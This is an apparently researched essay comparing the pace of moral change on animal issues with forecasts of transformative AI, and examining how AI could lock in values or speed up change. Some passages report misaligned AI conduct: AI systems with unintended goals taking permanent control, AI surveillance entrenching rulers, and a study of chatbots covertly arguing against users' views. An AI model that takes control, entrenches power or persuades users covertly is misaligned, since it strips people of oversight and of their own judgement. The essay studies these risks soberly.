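Officials who manage wildlife may hold older values after the public's values have changed. In the states whose wildlife agencies took part in the 2018 study, 34% of the public but only 8% of agency employees were mutualists, according to Ozbenian and Pfaffko. In states with more mutualists, the public also trusted the agencies less. The agencies get much of their money from hunting and fishing licences, which gives them a reason to keep serving hunters and anglers. But fewer people are buying licences, and most of the public would prefer to fund the agencies equally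 from licence fees and general taxes.

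## How long would moral change about animals take, and how soon might AI transform society?

None of the shifts in attitudes to animals is close to complete. American acceptance of medical testing on animals has fallen by 0.8 percentage points a year since 2001, to 45%. If 10% acceptance counts as near-consensus against it, acceptance has another 35 points to fall, which would take about 44 years at the same rate (35 ÷ 0.8). It would take about 21 years at 1.7 points a year, the pace at which support for same-sex marriage rose up to 2022. Both figures assume a steady rate and are illustrations, not forecasts.

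Cohort replacement alone would never reach that point. Suppose that new adults are 18 points less accepting than everyone else, as young Americans were in 2004, and that nobody changes their mind. After about 60 years, the older cohorts will have died and acceptance will level off at 27%. It will fall further only if later cohorts are even less accepting.

Acceptance of fur was 60% in 2001 and 57% in 2026, a difference smaller than the margin of error of a single poll. At that rate, acceptance would reach 10% in about 390 years, but the change is too small to support a reliable projection.

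Opposition to eating meat starts from a much lower base, with only 4% of American adults calling the practice morally wrong. If opposition grew as fast as support for same-sex marriage did, half of adults would hold that view in about 27 years. At the pace of change on animal testing, it would take about 58 years. Nothing in the polls suggests that opposition is growing at either rate. If every future cohort answered as today's 18-to-29-year-olds do, and nobody changed their mind, opposition would level off at 7%.

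### Why straight lines mislead

Sampling error alone makes the 44-year figure very uncertain. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 4 points. If true acceptance of animal testing was 49%, it had fallen more slowly since 2001 and had further to fall, so the same calculation gives 61 years. If it was 41%, the calculation gives 32 years.

Change can also speed up. Between 1973 and 1991, the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations rose by only 3.5 points, to about 15%. It reached half the population about 23 years later, though at the earlier rate that would have taken almost 180 years.

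A tipping point is one possible reason for such acceleration. People who privately disagree with a norm may keep quiet while they think they are alone, then speak up once they hear others do so, which encourages still more people to speak. But a tipping point need not be at 50%. Opinion on same-sex relations began to move quickly when only about one American in seven was fully accepting. So neither the near-even split on animal testing nor the 4% who condemn eating meat shows whether faster change is close.

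It is just as easy to overestimate how long a trend will continue. Support for same-sex marriage fell to 65% after 2022. Had it kept rising at its earlier pace, it would have reached 78% by 2026 and 90% by 2033. Gallup finds that the wider trend towards permissive attitudes has "largely plateaued or pulled back in recent years". For example, acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell from 70% in 2023 to 58% in 2026, according to FaithTalk 590's *Moral Acceptance of Birth Control, Gambling Drops Sharply in New Gallup Poll*. Acceptance of cloning animals rose from 32% in 2017 to 40% in 2018, but was down to 27% in 2026.

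These reversals also make the trend on animal testing harder to interpret. Gallup once described animal testing as one of the few issues on which Americans had become less accepting. In 2026, acceptance of five other behaviours, including birth control and gambling, dropped by six to nine points in a year. These behaviours have little in common with each other or with animal testing. Part of the latest 2-point fall in acceptance of testing may therefore come from a greater general readiness to call things wrong, which could pass.

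Even a trend that never reverses will probably slow near the end, when most of the people who still hold the old view are committed to it. A common way to model this is to assume that the odds, rather than the percentage, change at a constant rate. In 2001, 65 Americans accepted animal testing for every 35 who did not, or odds of 1.86 to 1. By 2026 the odds were 45 to 55, or 0.82 to 1, a fall of about 3.2% a year. At that rate, acceptance would take 61 years to reach 10%, compared with 44 if the percentage fell at a constant rate. For same-sex marriage, the same method applied to Gallup's figures gives 27 years instead of 21.

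New cohorts may not continue the trend either. The slower line takes 44 years, and in the 60-year replacement model nearly three-quarters of adults would be replaced in that time. Most of those future adults are still children or not yet born, so polls of adults don't include their views. Young Americans are already the age group most accepting of fur, although they are less accepting of animal testing than older Americans.

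All these figures describe the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Most population growth in the coming decades will happen in Africa and Asia, and people in many of the growing countries are eating more meat as they become richer. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the number of animals on farms at any one time, including invertebrates, could as much as double between 2023 and 2033.

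Worldwide acceptance of a farming practice can rise even if it rises in no single country, because populations grow at different rates. If two countries have equal populations, and 40% of people in the first and 80% in the second accept the practice, average acceptance is 60%. If acceptance in the first country then falls by 12 points over 30 years, while the second keeps its views and doubles its population, the average rises to 63%. Polls of only the first country would show steady moral change and miss this rise.

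### When AI developers and forecasters expect powerful AI

Many forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, after a study of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

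The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

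The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published some of the shortest forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

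METR's study was the biggest single reason for this forecast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model from Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as they now infer. A forecast that moved this far largely because of one study could move back if later evidence points the other way. The group also tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because some of the methods use Anthropic's own figures and others rely on researchers' reports of how much AI helps them.

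People at other leading companies also expect major advances soon. Demis Hassabis, who founded the company that became Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Earlier in 2026 he estimated three to five years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

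OpenAI's date is a target, but the company has published some evidence on its progress. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. They also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to become the main bottleneck, so the overall pace of research will probably rise less than the amount of code or the number of experiments.

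Not everyone in the field expects such rapid change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation but sees about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

They disagree mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research. Better AI could use the same computers and data more efficiently, which would produce still better AI, and so on. If this loop runs for long enough, it might compress ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thinks a large acceleration is more likely than not, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too limited for much confidence. METR's study cannot settle this, because a doubling of pace with human researchers still in charge does not show how far the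 loop would go without them.

Recent experience is evidence against dismissing the short forecasts as hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had mostly underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Nobody knows whether that ratio holds for longer forecasts. If it did, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine years.

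### How quickly AI could change society

Predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting when it will change society. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. A person can accept the first two and doubt the third, since electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

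In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Patients would not feel the full benefit until trials were redesigned.

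They also question how close AI is to automating research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption lags decades behind invention in many fields, partly because organisations need to know that a system is safe before they rely on it. Narayanan has since qualified this view in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), arguing that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but that the comparison with ordinary technologies holds only until some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

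The historical record suggests slow adoption, but people had to work out how to use every technology in that record. AI that can do most intellectual work could help to redesign factories, write the safety case for a regulator and train the staff. Some delays would remain, because elections follow a calendar, buildings take time to put up, and a drug trial may have to follow patients for five years. How many of these delays people would agree to remove is partly a political decision, so a precise forecast of how long the transition would take is hard to defend.

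### Comparing the two timetables

The table starts from the 45% of Americans who accepted animal testing in 2026 and shows how far that share would fall during transitions of three lengths, counted from now. The replacement column assumes the 18-point gap used above.

| Length of transition | How it could happen | Replacement alone | At the pace of animal testing since 2001 | At the pace of same-sex marriage up to 2022 |
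|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Superintelligence arrives by 2029 and transforms society almost at once | 0.9 points, to 44% | 2.4 points, to 43% | 5.1 points, to 40% |
| 10 years | AGI arrives around 2029 and institutions take seven more years to adapt | 3 points, to 42% | 8 points, to 37% | 17 points, to 28% |
| 30 years | AI arrives soon but spreads over decades | 9 points, to 36% | 24 points, to 21% | More than 35 points, to below 10% |

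The three-year row matches what Lifland and colleagues expect. It also fits the later end of Patel's range. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel predicts superintelligence by 2030, though earlier that year Patel thought it was probably most of a decade away. Erdil's median of 2040 falls between the lower two rows, and the thirty-year row is closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

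Over a three-year transition, even the fastest rate would move opinion by about 5 points, little more than the margin of error of a Gallup poll. Society would come out of the transition with roughly the moral views it holds today, unless opinion moved much faster than in either of these cases.

Over ten years, people changing their minds could shift public opinion noticeably, but generational replacement would contribute little. If views on animal testing changed as fast as views on same-sex marriage did, acceptance of testing would fall to 28% in that time, a clear shift but still well short of near-consensus against it.

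If AI's effects take thirty years, moral views on some issues could change in time. Opposition to animal testing could approach near-consensus, but only if opinion moved about one and a half times as fast as it has since 2001. Generational replacement alone would still be too slow, because with an 18-point gap between generations it would leave acceptance of animal testing at 36%.

The morality of eating meat would also remain unsettled. Even if opinion changed as fast as it did on same-sex marriage, the share of Americans who call eating meat wrong would rise from 4% to 9% in three years, 21% in ten and 55% in thirty. If it changed as fast as opinion on animal testing, the share would reach 28% in thirty years. Opposition to factory farming could spread much sooner, since many people who accept eating meat object to how farmers treat the animals. But moral opposition to eating meat itself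 would probably take more than thirty years to become the consensus, unless opinion changed faster than it has in any recorded period on same-sex marriage.

### When the deadline falls

The lengths in the table are deadlines for moral change only if values stay open to revision until the transition ends and then become fixed, and either assumption could be false. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until AI has a given capability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz considers it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass that point during 2027, and expects any loss of the ability to change course to be gradual.

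These dates can be far apart. Suppose an automated AI researcher exists in 2028, but laws, farms and laboratories take until 2048 to adapt, and voters keep their influence throughout. Opinion would have about 21 years to change, enough for acceptance of animal testing to fall to 10% if it moved as fast as opinion on same-sex marriage did. Treating a 2028 forecast for AGI as the deadline for moral change would therefore be wrong by two decades.

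The deadline could also come before most people notice any transformation. If a few governments or companies made irreversible decisions in 2028, later moral change would have little effect on those decisions, even if ordinary work and shopping took another twenty years to change. In that case, the three-year row would be the relevant one. When values become fixed therefore depends on who controls the transition and whether later generations can undo the decisions made during it.

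## How could AI fix present values or practices in place?

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, and most have failed because they died, their successors wanted other things, their officials had their own aims, or rivals and disasters upset their plans. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could remove most of these causes of change. They claim that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

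### What the argument needs

The argument rests on four premises:

1. People can store detailed values without losing anything. Writing preserves the text of a constitution, but later judges have to guess what its drafters would have thought about cases they never imagined. An AGI that understood the drafters' values could judge those cases itself. With error correction and copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort could destroy it.
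2. People can make AI hold the values they choose. This is known as the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that enough time and effort would, because developers can test an AI in many simulated emergencies and may learn to read its reasoning directly. An AI also need not share a human official's desire for status or survival.
3. The institution can prevent its values from drifting. New experiences change people's values, and the same may be true of AGI. For important decisions, the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original AI and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also consult many copies and follow the majority.
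4. Nobody can overthrow the institution. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. It could then build enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else and stop them from developing rival weapons.

If all four hold, the death of a leader no longer matters, and neither do disloyal staff or a new generation with different views.

One objection to the third premise is that majority voting cannot correct a mistake that every copy makes because of the same flaw. Voting does work well against random errors. If each of 11 copies had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong only about once in 3,400 cases. In a comment on the summary by Finnveden and colleagues, Wei Dai gives an example of a shared flaw. He imagines a civilisation committed to maximising pleasure, whose AI systems find a seemingly convincing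 argument for a method that produces twice as much. The argument exploits a weakness in how they all reason, and they end up maximising something else.

Finnveden broadly agreed that a civilisation can't be sure where continued thinking about its values will lead. A very cautious institution could forbid such thinking, or even halt technological progress, though that might leave it less able to survive.

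Lasting stability might also take less effort than this. Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values could settle by default if people stopped dying of old age, no major technologies remained to be invented, and AI could serve any goal equally well and with few resources.

### Lock-in and path-dependence

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some of the cases that worry him most, people in power could change course but never choose to. He prefers the term "path-dependence", meaning that an outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. Lock-in is an extreme case of this, in which an event greatly narrows the range of possible futures.

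For example, suppose the first worldwide treaty on AI does not mention animals. Later governments are free to amend it, so the omission is not locked in. But if they use it as the template for every later treaty, animals may stay excluded for centuries because a few negotiators happened to leave them out.

MacAskill describes several ways people could gain more control over the future. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of robotic soldiers and police, and use the original version of the AGI to check that later versions still follow the constitution. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's AI. People might also edit their own minds so that no evidence could shake a religious or political belief. Or they might stay alive and in power indefinitely.

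Other developments would remove sources of disruption. A single dominant power would face no competitors. Even without such a power, borders could stay where they are if territory became much easier to defend than to attack.

The design of new minds is the mechanism that bears most directly on generational change. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. If each generation gave its successors its own moral views, cohort replacement would no longer change moral views.

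A government's control could start out temporary and become permanent. A government that is likely to survive for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If each of these lengthening terms carried a 10% risk of losing power, the government would have a 59% chance of lasting through the first five, or 310 years. If every decade carried that risk, the chance would be only 4%. The argument therefore depends on rulers becoming steadily more secure, which few have managed so far. MacAskill expects this because AI would give them better surveillance, better forecasts and advice on how to stay in power.

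MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects of this kind. He expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That expected fall could reflect a one-in-three chance that everything will be settled this century, or certainty that some questions will be settled and others left open. The figure is a personal judgement about everything that makes the future better or worse, so it is not an estimate of the chance that any particular practice, such as factory farming, becomes permanent.

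### How chatbots might narrow moral opinion

AI could hold back moral change without anyone planning it. Developers train chatbots on what people write, people learn from the chatbots, and developers train the next models on what those people then write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could reduce the diversity of opinion and eventually fix false beliefs in place.

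In one mathematical model, each user forms a view from personal experience and shares it with a chatbot. The chatbot combines the users' views and reports the result. Users become more confident because they treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their opinions. The chatbot then learns from their increased confidence.

The outcome depends on a single number:

number of users × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

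Here *λ*₁ is the weight the chatbot gives to each user's view, and *λ*₂ is the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. On each trip from the users to the chatbot and back, the recycled confidence is multiplied by the number of users × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂. If this product is 0.9, the recycled confidence fades, and new experience eventually leads everyone to the truth. If it is 1.1, the recycled confidence grows by 10% each time until it outweighs new evidence, and everyone becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 users, the product reaches the threshold of 1 when both weights are just 0.1.

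Real populations may not cross that threshold so easily. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a chatbot with millions of users does not automatically exceed the threshold. In this version of the model, users also never talk to one another or realise they are hearing their own views repeated. The model also assumes a correct answer that people can learn from experience, which may not exist for moral questions.

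Qiu and colleagues then ran simulations in which 100 AI agents played the users and another AI played a trusted authority. The AIs discussed four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, opinions converged near one extreme or the other. On one topic, the agents' average opinion moved from about 0.5 to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the loop made opinions more alike but did not preserve the original average. If people behaved like these agents, which is far from certain, chatbots could produce a new consensus as easily as they entrench an old one.

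The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version, because most other influences change gradually.

On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Other measures mostly showed the same for two of the switches but were mixed for the third. Over the whole year, diversity on these value-laden subjects fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. In a further test of the most active 1% of users, all six versions pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

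Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, partly because something else could have changed when the versions did. The measure is also a weak guide to moral opinion. Someone who defends eating meat and someone who condemns it will mention many of the same concepts, so their messages could look alike.

Developers could not stop chatbots from influencing later models simply by removing AI-written text from the training data, because chatbots may already have influenced what people write themselves (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026, *The social consequences of AI delegation*). Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite experiments in which AI improved individuals' creative work but made their work more alike. They say that nobody has yet studied what happens when developers train new models on that more uniform work, and that it is unclear how often people let AI make important decisions for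 them. They expect less convergence if people use many different models, get personalised answers or distrust the advice.

### What current models absorb about animals

If chatbots do reinforce moral views, it matters which views their answers express. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested models from six families on 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species. In one, the speaker enjoys goose liver and does not care how it is made. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% to be morally wrong.

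The models' judgements followed Western custom. The models condemned 49% of statements about fur but only 28% of those about meat. In a separate writing task, they often wrote justifications for harming farmed animals but refused to write them for other animals. Newer or more capable models were not consistently more critical, though companies have since replaced most of the models in the study.

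These results do not show that AI simply repeats public opinion. Only 4% of Americans call eating meat morally wrong, so models that condemn 28% of statements about meat may be more critical than the public. The comparison is loose because many of the statements express indifference to suffering as well as a taste for meat. On a psychological questionnaire, the models also scored slightly lower for speciesism than people do. Chatbots might therefore nudge users towards more concern for animals in general while continuing to treat farmed animals as an exception.

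### Why developers can't easily choose the right values

Developers could build present moral views into AI, or try to avoid entrenching those views by giving AI more progressive ones. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that either approach could hold back moral progress.

Companies have a commercial reason to build the current moral consensus into AI, because people trust machines that agree with them. But moral change has often begun with a minority that persuaded everyone else through argument, example and sacrifice. Someone who takes moral questions to a machine hears less from such people. The machine's approval can also ease a guilty conscience, such as that of a person who dislikes factory farming but buys its products.

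Companies and governments could come to depend on the moral assumptions in an AI system, which would make those assumptions hard to remove. Kenward and Sinclair compare this to "frozen accidents" in English employment law, where rules written for masters and servants survived into the age of employers and employees because lawyers had built newer rules on top of them.

Building in progressive values raises a different problem, because somebody has to choose them. An engineer who builds in the majority's views can claim some democratic backing, but one who builds in a minority's views is imposing a personal judgement. Kenward and Sinclair also predict that people would resent moral advice from a machine, as they often resent people who seem to claim the moral high ground. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled trials in which AI was at least as persuasive as humans, which counts against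 that prediction as a general rule. The objection about legitimacy remains, and it is more serious if the machines are persuasive.

### Fixing a value or fixing a practice

A value and a practice can become fixed separately. If a treaty guaranteed livestock farming forever, the farms would stay even if most people came to oppose them. Or people might always regard animals as resources but stop farming them because a substitute was cheaper. Nothing would then protect animals from the next profitable use, such as growing organs for transplant.

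A practice is probably easier to fix in place than a value. An instruction to pay farmers a set amount for each cow needs little interpretation, so it leaves less room for the reasoning errors that Wei Dai described. Protecting "animal welfare" forever would require an AI to decide what welfare means for species and technologies that do not exist yet.

Laws are one way to protect a practice. If AI-enforced constitutions included bans on cell-grown meat like those in some American states, later majorities could not repeal them, even if their views had changed. Lawmakers might want only to protect farmers' jobs or a country's food supply, and need not be hostile to animals.

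Subsidies could work the same way. *Preventing Animal Suffering Lock-in* warns that an economic transition can build assumptions about animals into new subsidies, supply chains and infrastructure. An AI told to keep livestock farms profitable could raise payments whenever people bought less meat, so buying less would no longer reduce the number of animals farmed. Rules sometimes outlive their purpose. For example, a commenter on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* says that American ports have to keep paying dock workers after automating their jobs.

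AI could also strengthen factory farming by making it more efficient. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* describes livestock management systems spreading across millions of farms before campaigners can respond. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* adds that the robots and biological knowledge needed for cheap cell-grown meat would make ordinary meat cheaper too. If both cost almost nothing, people would eat whichever they preferred. *The future will be weirder than that*, by contrast, says that no plausible future contains both transformative AI and factory farms.

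Some practices at risk of becoming permanent are still small. *Preventing Animal Suffering Lock-in* cites a projection that the number of animals killed each year for food or feed will rise from 1.6 trillion in 2023 to 5.9 trillion in 2033, with a shift towards smaller species that farmers can keep more densely. It also describes a hypothetical in which companies farm insects by the trillion. An AI transition could entrench such an industry before most people form an opinion about it.

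The pessimistic essay on animal welfare posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 focuses more on political power. In its best case, fairly tame AI makes people rich, moral progress speeds up, and factory farming ends years before any values become fixed. But the author fears that a small group could take control within months or years of AI transforming the economy. Permanent authoritarian rule would then require only reliable mass surveillance and a public that prefers things as they are.

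Under such a government, the fate of farmed animals would depend on a few people's views rather than on public opinion. A ruler could close every factory farm in a day or keep them all open forever. MacAskill thinks dictators are less likely than other people to reconsider their values, because nobody can make them listen to opposing arguments.

The essay also speculates that people with endless entertainment might stop protesting, and that a society without human suffering might lose its sympathy for animals. Americans grew more sympathetic to wild animals as they became richer, which gives some reason to doubt these ideas.

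### Would the arrangement hold?

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, criticised an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, pointing out that living for ever does not keep values stable. Cities, nations and firms can outlast any individual, yet their values often change. Software does not age, but its users keep altering it, and it tends to stop working properly over time. Immortality also does not give anyone control of the world, since many immortal beings could go on competing.

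These comparisons count against the idea that AI's values would stay the same just because AI does not die. They are weaker against Finnveden and colleagues' proposal to restart original copies of an AI and compare their judgements, because a nation cannot bring back its founders when it faces a hard decision. But old software often fails because the world around it has changed, and a restarted AI would face the same difficulty. The more it had to learn about its new surroundings, the more likely its values would be to drift.

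Hanson also doubts that one AI could improve quickly enough to overpower everyone else. He considers this the only scenario MacAskill offers that comes close to explaining a permanent takeover. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill relies less on this scenario. Individual countries could fix their own laws in place, and groups of countries could sign AI-enforced treaties. A single country's laws would be less secure than a world government's, since foreign pressure or conquest could still overturn them.

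Alignment is a more basic obstacle, because nobody can fix a value in place using AI that does not reliably follow it. But Finnveden and colleagues warn that if developers keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, AI systems with unintended goals could take control for good. If that happened, public opinion on animals would stop mattering because people would no longer be in control.

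Alignment also does not have to be perfect to delay moral change. If an AI system reliably enforced a farming law for 60 years, the law would outlast most of the people who had voted for it. It would not be permanent, but several generations of animal advocates could spend their lives trying and failing to change it.

Competition could make it harder to keep present values or practices in place. In a talk published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), Millidge describes "AI polytheism", a world in which perhaps trillions of AI systems compete economically or militarily and none dominates. A country that spent heavily on preserving an outdated practice might fall behind its rivals and have to give it up.

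However, competition does not guarantee that values stay open to change. Hanson notes that it could favour whichever values make their holders most successful, until those values are the most common everywhere. Competition could also stop selecting between values if AI systems are equally good at gaining wealth and power whatever their final goals, as Finnveden and colleagues think possible. A country that values animals would then do as well as one that does not.

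Competition between countries may put little pressure on farming practices, because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they become richer. Suppose that preserving livestock farms cuts a country's economic growth from 10% a year to 9.9%. After a century, its economy would be only about 9% smaller than that of a rival that had given them up. A country that lost a similar amount of growth by closing its livestock farms would fall behind by just as little.

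## Could AI speed up moral change, or end practices without it?

AI might change moral views faster than generations replace each other, for example by arguing with millions of people at once. It might also make a practice obsolete, so that people give it up without deciding it was wrong. Researchers have tested AI persuasion directly, but the case that AI could make practices obsolete rests mostly on analogies and on how people respond to the substitutes now on sale.

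### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare.

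AI moved the ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Of the people who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of humans. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI increased the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

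AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

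AI probably can't become much more persuasive by writing faster, though more capable AI may find other ways to persuade. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and made it about 4 points less persuasive. The relationship is roughly logarithmic, so tripling the original 37 claims might add another 4 points, but few people could read more than 110 claims in a quarter of an hour.

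All these participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas in everyday use people decide what to discuss with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

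Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into an open argument. The same limit applies to using AI to speed up moral change, since people who would rather not think about slaughterhouses can avoid asking about them.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, although any political campaign could use it. The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than the experiment by Velez and colleagues, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot.

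### How long the effects last

A shift in opinion counts as moral change only if it lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of their participants five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

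If the 21-point effect that Velez and colleagues found faded in the same proportion, about 3 points would remain. Other experiments have followed people for shorter periods. Walter (2025) found in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* that the effects of chatbot conversations persisted after one month. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports effects lasting up to 21 days. Neither period is long enough to tell a lasting change from one that fades slowly.

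So these experiments mostly measure the kind of temporary influence that the settled dispositions model predicts. Most of them also asked about policies, and someone can turn against a policy because it costs too much without changing their view of right and wrong. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) covers a more clearly moral issue. In its experiment, conversations with AI made Americans more supportive of transgender rights.

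Even so, 1.9 points is about twice what generational replacement would add in three years with an 18-point gap between generations. If every adult had one such conversation a year, always with an AI arguing for the same side, and the lasting effects added up, opinion would move by 1.9 points a year, slightly faster than it did on same-sex marriage. The comparison is rough, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured average agreement, not the share of people in favour. A second conversation might also add less than the first, and most people would not agree to argue about ethics with an AI every year.

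### Conversations about animals and meat

The few experiments on attitudes toward animals are small or measure something other than lasting views. In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025), 101 people talked briefly with ChatGPT about eating meat. Afterwards they were less committed to eating it and less convinced that it is necessary and natural, but no less convinced that it is normal and nice. The study compared people's answers before and after the conversation, so some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

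In *Wild Narratives* (2024), 240 people talked with chatbots that represented animals. Those whose chatbot told its story in the first person, as the animal, had more positive attitudes and stronger intentions to help afterward. AI could therefore, in principle, give animals a weak imitation of the ability to speak to people as gay friends and relatives did. But users could dismiss the story because a machine had made it up.

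The largest relevant study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI models could persuade British adults to sign real petitions. One petition, from the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, called for an end to the suffering of mother pigs. Across all the petitions, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

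The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Large majorities already tell pollsters that factory farming is bad, so AI might help change the law by getting those people to act, even if it changed nobody's moral views.

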